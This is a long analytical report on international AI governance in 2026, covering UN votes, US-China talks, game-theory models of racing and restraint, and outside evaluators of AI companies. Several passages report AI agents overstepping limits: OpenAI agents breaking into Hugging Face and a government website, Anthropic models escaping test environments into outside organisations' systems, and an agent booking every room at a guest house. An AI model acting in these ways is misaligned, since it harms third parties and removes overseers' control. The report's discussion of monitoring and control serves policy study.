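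The explanations from other delegations fit his account poorly. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies, a concern close to the European one. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. The 57 votes against therefore can't all be read as opposition to the Panel or the Dialogue, and some of the yes votes probably had little to do with Russia.

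Some of the damage may still last. The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus, and any government that dislikes a later AI resolution can now point out that it is normal for states to divide on the subject. Delegations split on other topics too. The committee took recorded votes on 12 of the 13 texts it approved in that round.

The plenary is due to decide on the Russian draft in December 2026. Defeat would be unusual, and delay is more likely. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted all 39 resolutions recommended by the Second Committee, eight of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*. A year later, a procedural fight over an amendment forced the Assembly to postpone many texts from another committee, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts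 Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They face the question of how much a machine may do before a person has to approve it, and AI agents raise much the same question.

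Decisions under this convention need consensus, so one government can block any of them. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. The principles are not binding, and no treaty on autonomous weapons has followed. In November 2026, 72news cited a report in the Russian newspaper *Vzglyad* that the UN had postponed its discussion of regulating AI weapons until 2028. This is weak, second-hand evidence of a delay, but twelve years without a treaty show how hard it is to reach agreement.

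Progress can be faster in the Assembly, where no state has a veto, but the most important states may reject the resulting text. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one the year before. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia supports the UN as a forum for AI, but it has said that it sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI, and it left military uses out of its own November draft.

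Governments should find it somewhat easier to agree on rules for civilian agents. Requiring an AI travel agent to ask before it pays doesn't take a military advantage away from any country, and governments already regulate payments, consumer products and data. But much of what makes an agent commercially valuable also makes it militarily useful, above all the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The more capable the agents a rule covers, the more the negotiation will resemble the one on weapons.

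### Comparing the speeds

About 20 months separate the adoption of resolution 79/325 from the second Dialogue. If the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months, the slow end of the Panel's range, tasks get about 7 times longer in that period. At the fast end, four months, they get 32 times longer. If agents could complete one-hour tasks when the Assembly created the Dialogue, they would be able to complete tasks of between seven hours and four working days by the time delegates meet in New York.

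By the same estimate, task length roughly doubled or tripled in the six months governments took to write the resolution. If the trend lasted five years, which is uncertain, task length would double at least eight times during a negotiation as long as the one on cybercrime.

These numbers are too limited to show that diplomacy is hopeless. They come from software tasks, where a test can check the result, and progress may be slower in work with no clear right answer. Researchers measure the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need. They commonly count a task as within an agent's reach if the agent succeeds half the time, a rate too low for most people to trust it with a credit card.

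More importantly, a rule does not necessarily go out of date because agents get better. Portugal's rule on payments would make as much sense for an agent that works for a week as for one that works for ten minutes. A rule that prescribed a particular safety test would go out of date much sooner, since the next generation of models might recognise the test. A treaty on agents could therefore fix the basic duties and leave the tests to a technical body that meets more often. There is a similar arrangement in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its parties can make a decision, binding on all of them, to tighten limits on chemicals already listed, without a new round of ratification.

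The comparison understates the UN's delay because it counts only the time until a meeting, and that meeting will not make binding rules. Some dangers also develop in hours rather than months. In November 2026 a Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told the Security Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack was now under 24 hours, as EconoTimes reported. No assembly of governments can respond that quickly, so it can only agree in advance on who must respond and what obligations they have to the others.

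### Whether dialogue is a form of governance

Defenders of the Dialogue say that talking already changes what governments do. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the Global Network Initiative (an alliance of companies, civil society groups, investors and academics), calls the Dialogue a rare chance to revive cooperation while other opportunities are shrinking. It also describes the Dialogue as a counterweight to the Western governments that have dominated such meetings, and cites the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as a sign of the shift. On this view, the Dialogue governs by deciding who takes part and what they discuss, long before anyone drafts a law.

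There is some evidence that governments and the United Nations reuse earlier wording. The American-led resolution of March 2024 used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and two years later the United Nations made it the heading for one of the Geneva discussions. The human rights clause in Russia's November draft repeats the third convergence from Geneva almost word for word. Once governments have accepted a phrase, they find it hard to oppose, and officials and courts can begin to decide what it requires in their own countries.

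Sceptics can also cite the same clause. Belarus and North Korea co-sponsored it, and nobody expects it to change how either treats its citizens. Every government may be able to accept such language because they give up nothing by doing so. Meetings are also a burden, as Zambia pointed out, and a small foreign ministry that sends its one AI specialist to New York cannot use her at home that week. Guterres himself said in Geneva that participation must now turn into action. A government that wants no rules can also attend every session, praise the exchange of views and cite the next session as a reason to wait.

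Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), by five coalitions of civil society groups that took part in the first Dialogue, welcomed the event and recommended ways to make later ones more inclusive and effective.

The Dialogue has probably displaced little government action so far. Few of the countries that came to Geneva dropped a law on agents they were about to pass because of the two-day meeting, and for most of them the alternative was no discussion at all. The criticism that the Dialogue replaces action would become stronger if governments with the power to act, such as those with jurisdiction over the developers, began to use the UN process as an excuse not to.

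The Dialogue governs only weakly. It spreads information, gives certain phrases legitimacy and lets small states be heard, but it has not changed what any developer must do. The UN is the best place to settle broad principles, because no other forum can claim that nearly every country took part. It is less suited to working out the details of an approval step, which a group of willing governments or a large market's regulator could draft sooner and bring to the UN for others to adopt. A common understanding in 2027 that people must be able to stop an agent, and must approve its irreversible actions, would be a real advance on the four points from Geneva. But it would matter little to the guest house owner unless the governments of the countries where companies build the agents also accepted it.

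## Getting the United States and China to accept limits

If the American and Chinese governments both adopted Portugal's rule on payments, the rule would apply to nearly any agent that might book a room in Lisbon. If only one government did, its developers would complain that their rivals abroad could sell a more convenient product. In the last week of September 2026, the two governments disagreed publicly about global AI rules, then agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

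### What the companies asked the Security Council for

France held the Security Council presidency in September and called a meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. Britain had organised the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States the second in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). The new meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). A European diplomat told reporters beforehand that the central question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files.

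The Council heard four guests: Yoshua Bengio of the Scientific Panel, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All four wanted better incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), which gives the fullest account of their requests. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could report new threats. Amodei proposed that states notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue went furthest, suggesting that companies be required to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

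Altman and Amodei also asked for common tests. Amodei wanted the tests to cover misuse and loss of control, and he wanted verification systems that would let states check one another's commitments. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio called for licensing frontier AI.

Amodei and Bengio disagreed about how much the companies could do by themselves. Amodei said that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make its releases safe, but that the risks were bigger than any one company, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). "The race is not a law of nature," Bengio said. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and Bengio thought they were able to.

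Delangue worried more about who has powerful AI than about the technology itself, and he recommended open-source models as a way to spread it. According to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. This complicates the case for stricter guardrails, which may stop a model from helping the victims of an attack as well as the attackers.

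Executives rarely ask for international rules on their own products. Those who did had a commercial reason, because a common standard would spare each company from being the only careful one in the market. The requests may still have been sincere, but the executives were asking governments to solve a problem they had partly created.

Most of the governments that spoke were sympathetic. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN. Britain's Ed Miliband said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Russia's representative wanted humans to keep control of AI, but he said that each state should choose its own controls and that any international dialogue must rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Council members do not vote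 at such a briefing, and the American veto would have ruled out a binding decision anyway.

### The American answer

President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", and monitor it through the Department of Justice, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. Trump also renamed AI, and his officials now call it "superintelligence", or SI, a term researchers normally reserve for systems far more capable than people.

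Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He said the UN should therefore help countries share best practices and build their own expertise, and each country's legislators should then make rules for their own people. He did not object to international talks as long as they did not "drift towards global governance". MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he cited steps the United States has taken by itself, such as testing new models with the leading developers and setting up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security weaknesses.

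This position suits the United States, which has the most important developers. It already has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a global rule would give it no new power over them but would give other governments some. If American companies are as far ahead as Trump says, a limit on the most capable models would also affect them first.

Kratsios's argument is weaker for countries that only use the technology. His advice to build national expertise is sound, and the Scientific Panel had found that most countries need more of it. But Portugal could train a thousand AI experts and still be unable to make a Californian company hand over its logs.

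The position also has a drawback for the United States. American law does not reach most of what Chinese developers do, and Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the United States wants limits on those models, it needs either China's agreement or a way to pressure China.

### The Chinese answer

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI was "a shared asset for all humanity" and should not become a rich people's game. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said that technology giants should submit to the law and public oversight. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly "in their quest for digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.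 He argued that splitting the world into technological camps would produce incompatible standards and endanger everyone's security.

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. It voted for the Russian draft in November 2026. It has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang presented in July 2025 with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. At home, it already regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content.

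None of this is an offer to slow down. Fu asked the world to "attach equal importance to development and security", and China, which is trying to catch up, has little reason to accept a pause that would leave it in second place.

China gains much from its stance. Many developing countries fear exclusion from AI, and China can present itself as their advocate while its companies offer them cheap or open models. If AI belongs to all humanity, American restrictions on advanced chip sales look unjust. A headquarters in Shanghai would give China influence over the agenda. And as long as the United States blocks global rules, China can support them with little risk, because it doesn't have to show whether it would let foreign inspectors examine its own companies' models.

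The United States and China are closer in their positions than their speeches suggest. Both governments want to keep control of their own developers and say people must remain in charge of the technology. They disagree most about who should set international rules, and somewhat less about whether their own companies should face limits.

### When rivalry blocks an agreement

Even if both governments would be safer with limits, each may have a reason not to accept them. A simple game shows when this happens. Suppose each government can either restrain its developers, by requiring outside testing before they release powerful agents, or let them race. The scores below are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

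If both governments show restraint, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the other falls behind and gets 1. If both race, each spends heavily without gaining a lead and gets 2.

An agent that escapes human control could do damage in either country, whoever built it. Each government's score therefore falls by an expected loss (the size of the damage multiplied by its probability) whenever either government races. The table shows the scores with no loss, with a small loss (0.5 if one government races, 1 if both do) and with a larger loss (1.5 if one races, 2 if both do).

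| | No shared loss | Small loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, the other restrains | 4 and 1 | 3.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 and −0.5 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 0 each |

With the small loss, each government scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.5 points instead of 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0.5 if the rival races. So both race and end up with 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each if both had shown restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint would do little to change it unless breaking the promise had consequences.

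With the larger loss, a government whose rival restrains does better by restraining too, scoring 3 points instead of 2.5, so neither gains by cheating on an agreement to hold back. But if its rival races, it does better by racing, scoring 0 instead of −0.5. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects the other to do. With these numbers, a government should restrain if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to restrain. Trust and verification can both raise that estimate.

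Neither version is zero-sum, though Trump speaks of AI in roughly that way when he says that whoever wins it wins. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so no agreement can benefit both. In the table, the two governments have 6 points between them if they both restrain and at most 4 if they both race, so they have something to gain from a deal even without a shared danger. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman made a similar appeal to the Council, recalling that countries that compete and dislike each other have sometimes cooperated in the face of a powerful new technology.

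### What the game leaves out

In reality, the United States and China are not equal. If the leader would get 5 points from racing alone instead of 4, it would still keep 3.5 after the larger loss, so it would race. The country behind may race for a different reason, which is that mutual restraint would freeze it in second place. If restraint were worth only 2 points to it, it would do better to race alone for 2.5. Compensation can sometimes solve such problems. Trump and Xi Jinping discuss AI at the same meetings as tariffs, so in principle they could trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. In practice, the United States has been tightening its chip controls, which limit China's ability to race without the United States accepting any limit on its own.

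The losses in the table are also estimates, and the two governments may not share them. If American officials put the loss from a lone racer at 0.5 and Chinese officials put it at 1.5, the Americans will race and the Chinese, expecting this, will race too, so one sceptical government is enough to prevent a deal. Trump has publicly dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", and the Scientific Panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control, so negotiators have no agreed figure to work from. The UN could help the negotiation without leading it, by giving both sides the same evidence. But the Panel would have to persuade an American government that voted against appointing its members.

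The race also involves companies and other countries. Bengio directed his remark about choices at companies, which compete with rivals at home and abroad. A government that promised restraint would have to make all of its developers comply. If a capable developer in a third country raced ahead while the United States and China held back, both would be at the same disadvantage as a country that holds back alone. Few other countries could do this today, but as methods spread and open models improve, a deal between two governments will cover less of the danger.

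Realist scholars of international relations raise the more basic objection that governments care about how well they do compared with their rivals, because a rival that gains more now may later use its strength against them. If each government subtracts its rival's entire score from its own, mutual restraint in the larger-loss game is worth 0 and racing alone is worth 3. The game is then zero-sum, and the shared danger no longer affects the choice because it harms both sides equally.

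Mutual restraint can break down even between less extreme governments. With the larger loss of 1.5 points, it does so once each government cares more than a seventh as much about lowering its rival's score as about raising its own. If the loss from a lone racer were 3 points, restraint would survive until that fraction reached two fifths. Quite jealous rivals could therefore still cooperate if the danger were severe enough and they believed it was real.

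Governments that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Under the small loss, a government that breaks an agreement gains half a point once, and then loses two points in every later round if its rival races from then on. But a government that expects the winner of the AI race to win for good foresees no later rounds, so the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

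The objection about relative gains is strongest for military and cyber capabilities, where one side's advantage makes the other vulnerable. It matters less for a rule that an AI agent needs approval before booking travel. It hardly applies to a warning that an agent is out of control, which is close to what the two governments have discussed.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The AI talks took place alongside trade negotiations. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

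Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Late the next day, the White House announced that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and would set up a communication channel for incidents. China confirmed both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a report on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes the two announcements. They are nearly identical, but the Chinese one calls the technology AI, although the White House had said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". Since the two countries have not settled on a name for the technology, they may also be slow to agree on what counts as an incident.

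So far they have not published one. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In the attack on Hugging Face, American AI agents broke into an American company's systems, and they might as easily have entered a Chinese company's. China would not have been informed if the two countries had to report only attacks on each other. A duty to report any escape would have given China early warning, but it would also have revealed to a rival how capable an unreleased American model was. The incident at the guest house in Lisbon would fall below any threshold based on national security.

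Bessent described the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the Dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

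Six days later, his government announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres outside China. China threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese account of the meeting called for the two countries to manage AI risks together and keep the technology under human control, and did not mention chips. The incident channel had made little visible progress, and the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* still described it as something the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore". It is unclear whether the Dialogue held the session both governments had promised for November. Trump said at least minimal safeguards would be positive, but when reporters asked what that meant, he replied that he and Xi had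 not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The most substantial result came out a day later, when Bessent said in a television interview that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In one version he gave, the agreement covered "any military decisions", and in the other it covered only "major" military actions. The first would apply to a single drone's choice of target, while the second might apply only to the decision to start an operation. No written statement from the talks contains either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor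 the agreement.

The understanding is vague, but it covers military AI, which is outside the mandate of the UN's two new bodies. It also builds on one from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has yet accepted a limit on what its companies may develop. The channel and the exchange of testing methods could still raise each side's confidence that the other takes the danger seriously, which the larger-loss version of the game requires. The chip controls work against that confidence. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that reduce the need for presidents to intervene in every dispute. The talks are still some way from building such institutions.

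The next chance is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up much of their time, because tariff cuts remain unsettled and a trade truce expires on 10 January.

### What the Cold War suggests

The G20 summit in Miami also suggests that diplomacy between two powers can weaken wider forums. In July, Igor Patrick (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* that the United States had stripped the G20's agenda of much of its substance and was treating the summit as a setting for a meeting between the two presidents. According to Stan, the American government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. If the two powers settle matters between themselves, the other 191 members of the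 UN may have little left to negotiate.

American and Soviet arms control offers some reassurance. Commentators have compared the AI channel to the "red telephone", a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on the link in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. It did not limit any weapons, but within seven weeks they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They opened the treaty to every country, and more than 100 joined.

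The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed a similar path. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons demanded changes and won a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, and nearly every country now belongs to it. The UN gave other governments a place to bargain over the result, though it did not bring the superpowers together.

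Other agreements, such as the 1972 limits on long-range missiles and missile defences, never expanded beyond the United States and the Soviet Union. This was mostly because the two powers could cap their own arsenals without other countries' signatures, whereas they needed those signatures to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

An agreement on an AI incident channel can stay bilateral. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is more like the treaty of 1968, because the United States and China would both want every other country to observe it. Limits on agents that can attack computer systems could be bilateral or apply to every country. The two powers might want to keep such agents from everyone else while continuing to use their own. A treaty on those terms would allow only some countries to have the most capable agents, which Fu would find hard to reconcile with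 his speech about a rich people's game.

The precedents also show that details can take years to settle. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, but they did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The 1971 agreement specified what had to be reported, which the AI channel does not yet do. Even with the two superpowers leading, France and China refused to sign the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

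*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the US–China deal, coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes as three tracks that might eventually converge. The Cold War record makes that plausible for rules that the two powers want the whole world to follow. The UN would do well to have a text ready for such rules and to defend the interests of countries that did not take part in the talks. But it is badly placed to start the bargaining, because that depends on what Washington and Beijing believe about the danger and about each other.

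Any bargain over AI agents will be harder to keep than those of the 1960s because private companies own most of today's leading AI systems. The American and Soviet governments owned the weapons they were negotiating over and knew what they had. A government cannot credibly promise to limit an agent if it does not know what the agent can do.

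## Getting access to what private companies control

The company that built an AI agent has most of the information a government would need about it. Suppose the Portuguese authorities want to find out why an agent reserved every room at the guest house. They need its logs, the records of what it read and did. To see whether it would do the same again, they have to run the model many times. That takes a lot of computing power, and either the company's permission or a copy of the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. They would also like to know whether the company's next, unreleased model has the same weakness. And they need people who can interpret all this, many of whom work for the developers.

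Portugal has no quick way to get any of these from a company in California, and the UN has no right to them at all. In 2026 the leading American developers offered to give some outsiders access, on terms they mostly set themselves.

### Hosting computing power and controlling it

In 2025, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China, according to the United Nations panel's July report. If the other 191 UN members all agreed to inspect the data centres on their territory, their inspectors would reach only the remaining 10%. Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

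The Panel's figures show only where the machines are, but news reports often present them as a measure of control. The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026) describes the United States as "controlling" three-quarters of the computing power, and even a UN page, UN India's *AI explained*, describes it as "possessing" that share. A country that hosts a data centre can send in the police, seize the machines or cut the power. The company that operates the machines decides which models run on them, who may use them and how long to keep the logs. The company's home government can often give it orders too, even about machines abroad.

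In the Lisbon case, the Irish police could seize the servers, but the company in California could restart the agent in another country. A host country also may not know what its data centres are being used for. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes.

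The difference between hosting and controlling matters less for the United States, which has both the largest clusters and many of the companies that use them. It can be large for a smaller country, whose government gains some leverage by attracting an American data centre, since it could threaten to close it, but gets no say over the models. The American restrictions announced in November also depend on who uses advanced chips, since they target Chinese companies' use wherever the chips are.

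Public institutions are also losing ground to companies in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold each year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates, the companies' lead doubles about every two years. A UN laboratory that wanted to examine frontier models on its own machines would need a budget that grew just as fast, as well as access to the models' weights.

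### Why companies don't simply stop

A developer that found its unreleased agents dangerous could stop work on them without asking anyone. In an essay published in June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Anthropic attached this condition because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals while the technology keeps advancing, and the least careful developers may catch up. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

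Companies face the same dilemma as the American and Chinese governments, but they also have customers and investors to consider. The dilemma gives a company that wants to carry on a convenient argument. That argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their work for weeks in 2026 without waiting for the other.

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, is an obstacle to companies that want to pause together because it prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons for them. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

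The companies' legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little legal risk but also little assurance that rivals would stop. A formal agreement would carry the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove in court that the companies had an agreement.

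Safety may not be an accepted defence either. The US Supreme Court rejected American engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it had caused. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, adds that existing exemptions, including one for joint research, give only partial protection.

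Felstead argues that the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He thinks such a law is unlikely any time soon. A General Assembly resolution would probably not protect companies from conspiracy claims, but a treaty that became American law could.

### What companies promised in 2026

| Promise | Made to | Who can check it | What follows if a company breaks it |
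|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The public | Mainly the company | Criticism; the company can also rewrite the framework |
| Pauses in training | The public, in company announcements | Mainly the company | Criticism; the company decides when to resume |
| Amodei's three steps for slowing down | The public | Nobody yet, except for the outside evaluators | Criticism |
| Access for outside evaluators | The public and the evaluators | The evaluators, within the agreed limits | They can publish what they found or leave |
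| White House accord | The US president and the other signatories | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board | No legal penalty |

A safety framework is a company's own rules for which dangerous abilities to look for in a model and what to do if it finds them. The UN Panel noted that leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross the thresholds in these frameworks. But each developer defines its own thresholds, and nobody outside the company verifies whether a model has crossed one.

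Companies can also weaken their frameworks just when following them becomes a disadvantage. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the version of Anthropic's framework that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where the company had no significant lead over a competitor. A government that had relied on the old promise could not have held the company to it.

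After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, slowed its wider development and stopped work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight. After its own models got out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations, Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These steps must have delayed the companies' work, which makes them better evidence of concern than a speech. But each company chose what to stop and for how long, and no outsider could require it to fix the fault before resuming.

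On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research could catch up. He did not propose halting training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would first give independent evaluators lasting access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

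Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly does not count this as support for any specific policy. The essay therefore produced two definite commitments to the first step, but none to a slower pace.

### Letting evaluators in

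There is a strong case for giving outside evaluators access earlier in development. Until recently, they often tested a model only in its final form, shortly before the company released it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends partly on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every agent it runs internally, and testing a finished model cannot reveal these. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be one of these evaluators and now assesses OpenAI, but the Hugging Face incident supports its argument.

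In October, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to METR, the non-profit that investigated that case, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR has six people there, and Anthropic's staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal material and details of the models' architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR will publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can ask METR to redact information in categories they agreed in advance, and METR may tell readers that it has made redactions.

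Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, the only one in the highest of its three tiers, according to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. SecureBio, which Anthropic also named, is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside large banks. That comparison is generous, because bank supervisors answer to a public authority that can punish the bank, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

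Anthropic says evaluators should be financially independent of the companies they assess, but its choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator seems to conflict with that. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

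Critics question METR's independence too. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That tie is looser than a contract, and METR's freedom to publish lets readers judge its work. The same article says Anthropic is paying Accenture a billion dollars over five years. Tom's Guide instead describes the billion as the minimum each firm expects to invest in AI safety.

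On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which suggests that a company can easily replace a demanding promise with a milder one.

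Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators will achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings do not influence a company's decisions. Anthropic's agreement with METR goes a fair way towards providing access. Influence over decisions is harder to secure by private contract, since a company that disagrees with its evaluators can still go ahead.

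The right to publish is the most useful part of these arrangements for the UN. Regular reports from inside the companies would give the Scientific Panel evidence on more than the occasional disaster. The Panel could also ask to join the evaluators or, failing that, to submit questions through them. A refusal would at least be public.

### The White House accord

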